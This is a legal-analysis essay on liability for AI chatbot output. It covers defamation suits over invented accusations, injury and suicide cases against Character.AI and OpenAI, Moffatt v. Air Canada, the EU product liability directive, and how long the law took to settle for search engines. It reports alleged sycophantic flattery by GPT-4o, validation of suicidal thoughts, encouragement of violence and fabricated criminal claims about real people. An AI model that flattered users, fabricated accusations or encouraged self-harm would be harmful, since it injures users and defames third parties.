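Starbuck says that Gemini, when questioned, generated text describing its own "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If Gemini did have such a bias, Google would have lied about him on purpose. Google replied that somebody must have manipulated the chatbot into generating that text.

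Adams declined to assume this. She thought the system might be able to examine its own programming, discover that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. She wrote that, "sensational as that theory may be", she would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

Eugene Volokh calls such admissions red herrings in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He doubts that a chatbot's statements are even evidence of the facts. The way these models work supports him, because a model that continues a conversation with likely words can produce a confession for a suspicious questioner just as it produces a criminal record. Gemini also wrote that it had a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms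 spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The many false answers are some evidence of such a tendency, but they don't show why it exists, and Gemini's training wouldn't normally give it information about what Google's executives intended.

Adams had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour, which explains most of her caution. But the same rule allows a judge to reject unreasonable inferences, and she could have done so here and still let the case proceed on the complaints alone. If Google did build in such a bias, its documents and its engineers' testimony should show it, and Gemini's confession will add very little. Without that evidence, the confession is weak proof, particularly since Starbuck would have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

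### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has evidence of harm that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, although the government had never sued it.

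Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) compares an AI summary with the four pages it cited. Two of them, the attorney general's announcement and a local news report, covered a lawsuit that the attorney general brought against other solar companies in 2022. The announcement lists ten solar-related parties, but neither page mentions Wolf River. The other two were a newspaper article about hidden fees and a customer review, and neither says that the attorney general had sued Wolf River.

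Google's autocomplete also suggested the searches "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". The summaries these searches produced were inconsistent. According to one, the company was facing a lawsuit. According to another, the attorney general had sued it in 2022 along with other installers. A third listed it among solar lenders, although it doesn't lend money.

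Wolf River may find it harder to prove how much of its loss came from the false report of a lawsuit. In its complaint, it disputes each claim in the first summary but doesn't deny there that the newspaper article and the review describe high-pressure selling. If they do, Google could argue that some customers left because of criticism that other people had published. At least one customer seems to have left because of the reported lawsuit. On 5 March 2025 this customer raised it with Wolf River, heard from the chief executive that it was false, and cancelled a $150,000 contract anyway.

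Wolf River sued on 11 March 2025. It told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and in June it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Google then tried to move the case to federal court, where judges are reputed to dismiss cases more readily. In January 2026 federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court because Google had missed the thirty-day deadline, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of real losses. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have assessed those losses or decided whether Google was at fault.

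### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

In defamation cases, fault usually depends on what a writer or editor knew when they decided to publish. Nobody at Google decided to publish the chatbot's false claim that Starbuck had shot a man, so a claimant has to look for fault in how the company designed the system or responded to complaints.

A claimant alleging negligent design needs to identify a precaution that the company could reasonably have taken, not just show that models hallucinate. Cason was right that liability for hallucination alone would be liability without fault, whatever the law called it. Wolf River could fairly easily suggest a precaution. Google's system cited an announcement that listed the defendants, and Wolf River was not among them, so a program that compared each accusation with its cited page might have caught the mistake. Xu and colleagues used an automated checker,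 so the technique exists, although Google could dispute its accuracy and cost. A claimant harmed by a chatbot answer that cites no page can't rely on that check, but might argue that the system should decline to accuse a private person of a crime when it has no source.

Courts would then have to decide how much care is enough. Cason measured OpenAI against the skill normally exercised in its profession. Goldman objects in his post that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard and will always meet it, while smaller developers may not be able to afford the same measures. Disputes over what the industry is, and whether a newer method would have worked better, could also be long and expensive. These are real problems, but Wolf River's argument would not depend much on industry custom if it could show that a simple comparison with the sources would have removed the false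 claim about a lawsuit.

Actual malice is harder to apply to a machine. Volokh explains that the knowledge must be Google's, not its AI's. Delaware law also requires a claimant suing an institution to "bring home" the knowledge to the people there who were responsible for the publication. For a newspaper article, these are usually the reporter and the editors. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not show what its engineers knew. Adams answered that managing such a product is a team effort, and that the lawyers might turn out to be among the people responsible.

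A workable rule for actual malice would probably look at what the company's staff did with a complaint, such as whether anybody checked it and whether they had a practical way to stop the statement. If a public figure instead had to find one engineer who knew a particular sentence was false and let the model write it, almost nobody would ever win. But a court that pooled everything anyone at the company had read would let a public figure establish actual malice just by sending a letter, even if the letter was wrong.

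Complaints may do more for a claimant against a chatbot than against a newspaper. By the time a newspaper gets an angry letter, it has usually printed the article already, and the letter can't show what the editors knew beforehand. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the company may be publishing a statement again after learning that it is false. Google received both of Starbuck's 2025 complaints before any of the 22 statements in his lawsuit. (Neither of the arguments that Adams decided on publication and malice depended on Section 230.)

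The difficulty is that Google's AI made different false claims about Starbuck. Adams thought Starbuck's letters might have identified all 22 statements, but that seems unlikely for some of them unless the AI had already produced the same accusations before mid-August. Google could not have learned from a letter complaining that Gemini had called him a sexual abuser that it would later invent a shooting, but it would have learned that the system kept inventing crimes about him. In *Walters*, general knowledge that a model makes mistakes was not enough for actual malice, and no court has yet decided whether knowledge that it makes them about a particular person is specific enough to count as reckless disregard.

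Google also said Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority requiring a complaint to include this, but the question will matter later. Google could have stopped Gemini from answering any questions about him, but that would also have hidden accurate information about a public figure. Blocking only unsourced criminal accusations about him would have withheld much less from readers.

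### Should a warning defeat the claim?

Cason considered OpenAI's warnings both in deciding what a reader in Riehl's position would have taken the text to mean and as evidence that OpenAI had tried to prevent harm. Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, an American think tank, defends this result because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. OpenAI, for instance, tells users in its terms that they must check the output for accuracy.

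The problem with this argument is that it would let almost any developer avoid liability by adding a warning under the text box. Goldman observes in his post that this whole kind of lawsuit would then be moot. A general warning doesn't show readers which sentence to distrust. It also conflicts with the reason people use the product. In his complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), Starbuck argues that an AI tool would be worthless if its users had to verify everything. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the Munich court likewise rejected Google's argument that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly.

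Readers' habits may weaken the argument further. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects people to check AI output less as they trust it more, despite any disclaimers. If so, Cason's description of a reasonable reader, which was fair for a sceptical journalist in 2023, may not fit an ordinary customer now.

Wolf River lost a contract even though its chief executive had directly denied to the customer that the state had sued the firm, which is much better than a general warning. A doubt is enough to put off someone choosing an installer if another firm will do the same work. A rule that required the reader to have fully believed the statement would therefore miss a good deal of real commercial harm.

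Courts should still give warnings some weight, especially specific ones. ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT's first response to Riehl was that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, which gave him a strong reason to distrust a later summary of it. Google's eventual warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with a dubious firm was similarly useful because it addressed the mistake directly. A court can treat such warnings as evidence of what a particular reader understood, as Cason largely did, without letting a standard disclaimer decide every case. Adams left the matter open, refusing to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of their wording and of whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

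### Canada and England

Fault is much less of an obstacle in Canada. Under its common law of defamation, a claimant has to prove that the words were defamatory, referred to the claimant and reached somebody else. The court then presumes that the words were false and caused harm, and the defendant has to establish a defence. *MacIsaac v. Google*, in Ontario, would test how this applies to an AI summary. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued after Google's summary wrongly described him as a sex offender and a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled one of his concerts because of it. Unlike an American claimant, he wouldn't need to show that Google designed its system carelessly, so a dispute over whether Google published the summary could matter much more.

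English law doesn't require proof of negligence in the same way, but under the Defamation Act 2013 a claimant has to show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks Walters would probably have struggled to show this, because only one person read the accusation and he didn't believe it. Even a claimant with a better case might find it hard to show how many people saw a statement when each user gets a different answer.

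She also thinks English law has not settled who publishes a chatbot's statement. A company that runs a chatbot could rely on Mr Justice Eady's 2009 ruling about Google's snippet and argue that its staff were no more involved in writing an answer than Google's were in writing the snippet. But a person had written the words in the snippet. If a judge applied Eady's reasoning to an accusation invented by a model, the accusation might have no publisher.

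## Does the search precedent help when the harm is injury or death?

Almost everyone who sued a search company wanted to protect a reputation, a private life or a copyright. Many of the people now suing AI companies have lost a child or been injured. They allege that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, helped somebody prepare a shooting or kept a sick person from seeing a doctor. Defamation law doesn't apply to these cases because the text need not contain anything false about anybody, and the person harmed is usually the user who read it or someone the user attacked.

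Suppose a homeowner reads the false summary about Tarnbrook Roofing, decides to repair his own roof and asks a chatbot how to set up a ladder. It gives him a dangerously steep angle, and he falls. In the United States, his claim would fall under state injury law and could take two main forms. For negligence, he would have to show that the chatbot's maker owed him a duty of care and was careless. For strict product liability, he would have to show that a defective product hurt him, but he wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A product can be defective because of a flaw in its design or because it lacks a necessary warning.

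If the homeowner had found the wrong angle on a web page through Google, Section 230 would almost certainly have protected Google, because somebody else wrote the page. It is doubtful that Section 230 protects a company from liability for a sentence its own model generated. Older cases about books may be more useful to the company.

### Why a book is not a product

Two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book. Judge Sneed, writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected their claims in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

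Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. Strict liability makes businesses that sell dangerous goods bear the cost of accidents. He thought applying it to words would deter people from writing about anything that might lead to an injury. The plaintiffs suggested limiting it to instructions for dangerous activities, but he saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

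The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. Sneed also refused to require a warning that the information was incomplete, because Putnam would have had to check the text to know what to warn about.

The plaintiffs' best argument was that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Sneed compared a chart to a compass because both are technical tools, and he compared the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. He added that software might resemble the compass if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

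An AI company can cite *Winter* against the homeowner, whose ladder instructions would fit easily into a handbook. The refusal to impose strict liability on ideas protects authors as much as publishers. But the negligence ruling depended on Putnam having published somebody else's book, and a company whose model composed the instructions has no outside author. Sneed's remark about software also leaves room for argument. If the homeowner enters the height of his wall and asks where to put the foot of the ladder, the reply is much like an instrument reading, while general advice on ladders is more like a book chapter, and one model can give both in the same answer.

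### The design-defect route

Three young men died in Wisconsin in May 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour. Minutes earlier, one of them had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. The app awarded trophies without telling users how to earn them, and many suspected that a speed of 100 miles per hour would earn one. The parents of two of the victims sued the app's maker, Snap, for negligence, alleging that it knew or should have known that the app encouraged young drivers to speed. A trial judge dismissed the claim under Section 230.

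Judge Wardlaw (2021), in *Lemmon v. Snap*, reversed that decision for the Ninth Circuit. She reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from a publisher's decisions about what to print or remove. Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users posted. The claim also didn't rest on third-party content, because Snap had built the filter and the reward system. In a footnote, she limited the ruling by saying that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the victims other users' posts about speeding.

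Lawyers disagree about how many defective-design claims the Ninth Circuit's Snapchat ruling allows. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought the opinion could mean that Section 230 never applies to such claims. He thought it more likely that the statute still applies when the alleged defect produces third-party content, and he expected most lawsuits to fall into that category.

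The social media addiction cases tested the broader use of the idea. In the California state courts, the judge let a negligence claim proceed because the complaint set out several theories that Section 230 did not bar (*Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike*, 2024). She also recognised that some of the allegations could be read as trying to hold the companies liable for publishing other people's posts. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the first trial began in Los Angeles in January 2026, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). In March the jury found both negligent and awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a young woman who had used their services since childhood.

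One jury's verdict shows that a claim about a platform's design can get past Section 230 and persuade jurors, although it doesn't bind any other court.

People suing over a chatbot probably need *Lemmon* more to argue that a software designer can owe its users a manufacturer's duty of care than to get around Section 230, since the chatbot's text is less likely to count as third-party content. *Winter* is an obstacle only if an idea caused the injury.

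### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the chatbot urged him to "come home".

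That exchange offers no basis for a defamation claim, and out of context it is barely advice. His mother, Megan Garcia, therefore focused her complaint largely on how the company had built the app. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages and offered no way to report a problem, and that its characters stuttered, displayed a typing indicator and often insisted they were real people. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had previously employed the founders and rehired them in a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

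Secondary accounts differ on whether the defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) relied on Section 230. Judge Anne Conway's 49-page order of May 2025, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, never mentions the statute. According to the order, the defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that Character.AI was not a product. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the order makes no findings about what happened to Sewell.

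On speech, the company compared the case to failed lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference", its lawyer wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. The older cases support this argument. AEI describes a large body of precedent for dismissing negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

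The company relied on its users' right to receive speech, and Conway agreed that it could assert that right on their behalf. But she thought the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared chatbots to video games, which she found insufficient because the Supreme Court had protected games on the grounds that they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and play. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes any expressive choice when it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful.

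Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She left open whether a chatbot's words are protected.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the judge's doubt that chatbot output is speech plainly wrong, because strings of words are speech. He thinks the real difficulty is identifying the speaker. He suspects that the defendants emphasised listeners' rights so that they could still deny being publishers if sued for defamation. Companies defending autocomplete similarly had to choose whether to call a suggestion their own expression or attribute it to their users.

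Free-speech groups also worried about the precedent. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early rulings on a new medium can remain the accepted default for decades, and asked for appellate guidance as soon as possible. EFF warned that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. On the other side, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told Conway that the output lacks human intent because a statistical process generates it.

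EFF's example is a good reason to treat the output as speech, but it doesn't settle a lawsuit over an injury. Libel is speech too, and courts award damages for it under rules that leave room for honest mistakes. Even if Conway had called the output speech, she would still have had to decide how much protection it gets against a claim of careless design. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California held that predictive algorithms for choosing "interesting" content are not protected speech. That later ruling adds little on this point because those algorithms select other people's posts and don't write anything.

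### Where the app stops and its words begin

Conway accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. But she relied on a Florida trial court's decision that the Lyft app was a product. The court reached that decision because the plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the way the app distracted drivers, not any idea it expressed. Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that although the conversations may have harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

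Goldman considers this line illusory, since nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does. He also argued that the First Amendment forbids governments to require age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. (The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.)

The line works reasonably well for an age check or a reporting button, which a company could add without changing a word of any conversation. It works badly for the stuttering and the claims to be human, which are design choices but consist of text. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, which matters a great deal in the cases against OpenAI, is also a design choice that consists of text.

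Florida negligence law usually holds people liable for another person's suicide only if they had physical custody of that person. Conway found a duty anyway, because the defendants had allegedly released something that created a foreseeable risk they were in a position to control. She also let the claims against Google continue, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. Goldman objects that anyone who provides a model for another company's chatbot might then be strictly liable for what the chatbot does. Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

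No higher court reviewed the *Garcia* ruling. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases. *Garcia* is therefore a trial judge's ruling on untested allegations. Plaintiffs can cite it as an example, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

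### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says the complaint alleges that the GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The legal claims are similar to those in Garcia's case. According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, the parents argue that ChatGPT was badly designed and that OpenAI did not warn users of its dangers, and they plead each point under both strict liability and negligence. They also sue for wrongful death and under the state's statute against unfair competition.

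In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility, attributed any harm to misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than a hundred times. Each side's account could be partly true, because a long record of conversations can contain many referrals to a helpline as well as passages that undermine them. A jury would have to decide which mattered.

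Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawsuits' central allegation, according to Fortune (2025), is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users. If documents support this, the plaintiffs will have evidence of decisions made by people at OpenAI, which are easier to judge by ordinary standards of care than a single sentence from a model.

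In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination assigns related lawsuits to one judge for the stages before trial. Despite the title, it doesn't mean the court has accepted that ChatGPT is a product.

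The best available count comes from a hearing on 24 July. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT led people to kill or otherwise harm themselves. Swift also reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, though those lawyers have an interest in the litigation looking large. OpenAI has also reported that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they intended to file new cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

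#### Medical advice

A Florida pastor suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication and was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

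*Winter* is a bigger obstacle here than in the suicide cases, because the injury allegedly came from information the user followed. General advice about embolisms resembles the mushroom encyclopedia. The tapering schedule may be easier to sue over, because it was allegedly made for one patient and one drug, which makes it closer to the output of an instrument. The licensing argument likens the chatbot to a doctor, who owes patients a duty of care, and so avoids the comparison with books. To accept it, a court would have to apply a professional's duty to a company that says its product is not a professional.

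#### Violence against other people

A woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

That defence would be harder to use in other shooting cases that Edelson has brought. The complaints allege that OpenAI did nothing when the attacker opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly.

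These cases come closest to the notice-based liability that many countries adopted for search engines, except that the company learns of the danger from its own monitoring instead of from a complaint. In most injury cases a complaint would come too late. R.S. could write to Google and have an autocomplete suggestion removed, but the family of someone who has died typically discovers the conversations afterwards. A rule based on what the company already knew would help some victims. It would also recreate the problem in the Prodigy case, because a company that watches for dangerous conversations learns more than one that doesn't, and so faces more liability. Courts could avoid this by also asking what a careful company would have looked for. JURIST reports OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million of its users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI could hardly call the risk in suicide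 cases unforeseeable.

#### The states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

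A claim that a company misdescribed its product is about the company's own marketing, so it depends much less on whether the chatbot's text is a product, an idea or protected speech. The states also don't have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death in order to show that the marketing was misleading. They may therefore get a ruling against OpenAI sooner than the families do, although it would do less to settle who pays for an injury. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that ChatGPT was defective or that it caused anyone's death.

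### When a business's own chatbot gives the advice

If the homeowner had asked a chatbot on a ladder manufacturer's website, a Canadian case suggests that he would have a simpler claim. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

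In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This means a careless false statement by someone who owes the listener a duty of care, and the tribunal found that Air Canada owed that duty to Moffatt, its customer. The airline had suggested that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

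The decision is weak precedent for larger claims. It does not bind other courts, the loss was purely financial, and the chatbot predated ChatGPT's release, so it was probably not a large language model. The result doesn't depend on the technology, though. The airline was talking about its own fares to its own customer, so it was not an intermediary for third-party content. Even *Winter* leaves room for such a claim. Sneed noted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, and cited a magazine that had to answer for a product because the magazine had examined and endorsed it with a seal of approval.

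A ladder company that answers questions about its ladders, or a pharmacy that answers questions about its medicines, looks much more like Air Canada than Putnam. The developer of a general chatbot can reply that it has not promised anyone expertise in ladders. The strength of that reply will depend partly on how the developer has advertised the product.

### Software as a product in the European Union

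American judges have to decide case by case whether software is a product, while EU legislation now says that it is. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claims over older products stay under the 1985 rules it replaces. A substantial modification can make a product count as a new one, so a model that its developer keeps updating may move from the old rules to the new ones.

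The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service.

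A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use matters for chatbots because a company that forbids children from using its product in its terms may still be able to foresee that they will.

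The directive also makes these claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also normally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about hallucinations, which developers have studied for years.

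It is less clear whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held, much as Sneed had, that inaccurate advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this distinction. According to its preamble, information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of an e-book.

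The developer of a chatbot will say that the ladder instructions are information. The homeowner will say that the wrong angle is a malfunction of the software, like a wrong reading from a faulty thermometer. His argument seems stronger, because the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the software itself produced the wrong angle. But the directive's reference to AI doesn't settle the point, since the directive would still cover AI systems that steer cars or control machines if the Court of Justice rejected his argument. Until the court rules, claimants will probably plead defects such as missing safeguards alongside the wrong answer, as Garcia did.

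The directive's list of harms is much narrower than its definition of a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Only human beings can claim. Under the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves and are left to other laws. Damage to reputation isn't on the list either. The directive is about safety, and each member state already has its own defamation law, with defences for truth and opinion that strict product liability would bypass.

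The homeowner who fell could therefore claim under the directive in an EU country, but Tarnbrook Roofing could not, even if the same AI product caused both losses. Tarnbrook's owner might have a claim only if the false accusation caused him a diagnosable illness, and he would then have to persuade a court that software that libels people is unsafe.

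## Will the law on language models take another decade to settle?

Sadeddine and colleagues predict that language models will occupy the courts for more than a decade, about as long as they say search engines did. Enough cases now have dates to test this prediction. Ten years from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is late 2032, while ten years from the first reasoned judgment on its output is May 2035. The choice of starting point moves the prediction by two and a half years, and the choice of end point can move it by much more.

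### What counts as settled

A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other trial judges. A sensible point to call the law settled is the first statute, or the first ruling by a country's highest court, that establishes whether a company is liable for this kind of content and from what moment. Before Tarnbrook Roofing spent money on a lawsuit, a lawyer could then tell it with some confidence whether it would win.

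This definition of "settled" is generous, because the rules often kept changing afterwards. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a high threshold for links in 2018 and dropped it for data protection claims in 2020. Australia's High Court decided *Defteros* in 2022, and legislation changed much of the law on the subject two years later. Section 230 had been in force for thirty years when the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that companies can't normally use it to appeal before a final judgment. If "settled" meant that the rules had stopped changing, the law on search engines wouldn't be settled either.

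### The dates for search

The table dates search results in every country from Google's launch in 1998, although local versions came later. The suits and rulings it lists are the leading ones, so a forgotten earlier case could shift a row by a few years.

| Legal system and feature | Launch | First suit | First reasoned ruling | Highest court or statute | Years from launch to settlement | Years from first ruling to settlement |
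|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, results (defamation) | 1998 | 2004 (*Parker*) | 2006 (*Parker*) | 1996 (Section 230) | Statute came first | Statute came first |
| Germany, autocomplete | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2013 | 4 | 2 |
| Germany, links | 1998 | 2014 | 2015 | 2018 | 20 | 3 |
| European Union, delisting | 1998 | 2010 (complaint to a regulator) | 2010 (the regulator's decision) | 2014 (*Google Spain*) | 16 | 4 |
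| Argentina, results | 1998 | 2009 or earlier | 2009 (*Da Cunha*) | 2014 (*Rodríguez*) | 16 | 5 |
| Australia, results | 1998 | 2011 or earlier | 2012 (*Trkulja*) | 2022 (*Defteros*) | 24 | 10 |

Outside the United States, the law on ordinary search results took between 16 and 24 years from launch to settle, well beyond "over a decade". Most of that time passed before any court had ruled: 11 of the 16 years in Argentina, and 17 of the 20 in the German row on links. The highest court usually ruled within five years of the first ruling. Australia took longer, and the total grows by another two years if the end point is the exemption for search engines that began to apply in July 2024.

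The United States doesn't fit the pattern. Congress passed Section 230 two years before Google launched, and in 1997 the Fourth Circuit rejected notice-based liability in *Zeran*, so the main question already had an answer when Parker sued. *O'Kroley* in 2016 and *Marshall's Locksmith* in 2019 came ten and thirteen years after the first *Parker* ruling, but in those cases the courts were applying an existing rule to a snippet and a map pin. American courts didn't spend a decade finding a rule for search engines, so their experience is weak evidence of how long they need when no statute clearly applies.

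Appeals and further proceedings kept individual cases in court for years. The model María Belén Rodríguez won at first instance in March 2010, largely lost on appeal more than three years later, in May 2013, and received a Supreme Court ruling on 28 October 2014, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Rodríguez v. Google and Another*. Janice Duffy won her trial in 2015 and Google's appeal failed in 2017, but she was still in court over continuing publication in 2023. When Milorad Trkulja's second claim reached the High Court in 2018, he won only the right to continue it.

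The last column probably makes courts look faster than they are, because it includes only disputes that somebody litigated to the end. Some questions about search are still unsettled. Eady's 2009 ruling that Google doesn't publish its snippets never reached the United Kingdom's highest court, and autocomplete never produced a leading American case.

### The dates for language models

| Case | Filed | First reasoned ruling | Months from filing | Months from ChatGPT's release | Position in early December 2026 |
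|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | June 2023 | May 2025 | 23 | 30 | OpenAI won |
| *Garcia* | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 | 30 | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Bouck* | 2025 | March 2026 | Under 15 | 40 | Dismissed in June 2026 |
| Verlagshaus24 (Munich) | Early 2026 | May 2026 | Under 4 | 42 | Google has announced an appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google LLC* | October 2025 | July 2026 | 9 | 44 | Continuing |

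Judge Cason had refused to dismiss Walters's claim by January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). The table counts her later judgment because in it she explained how the elements of defamation apply to a chatbot's answer.

Courts took about as long to first rule on language models as on autocomplete, which is the closer comparison from search because Google's software supplied the words. The ruling in Walters came two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Google added autocomplete to its German search engine in April 2009, and the Cologne Regional Court gave its full judgment in October 2011, also two and a half years later. The ruling in Parker took longer, coming about seven and a half years after Google's launch.

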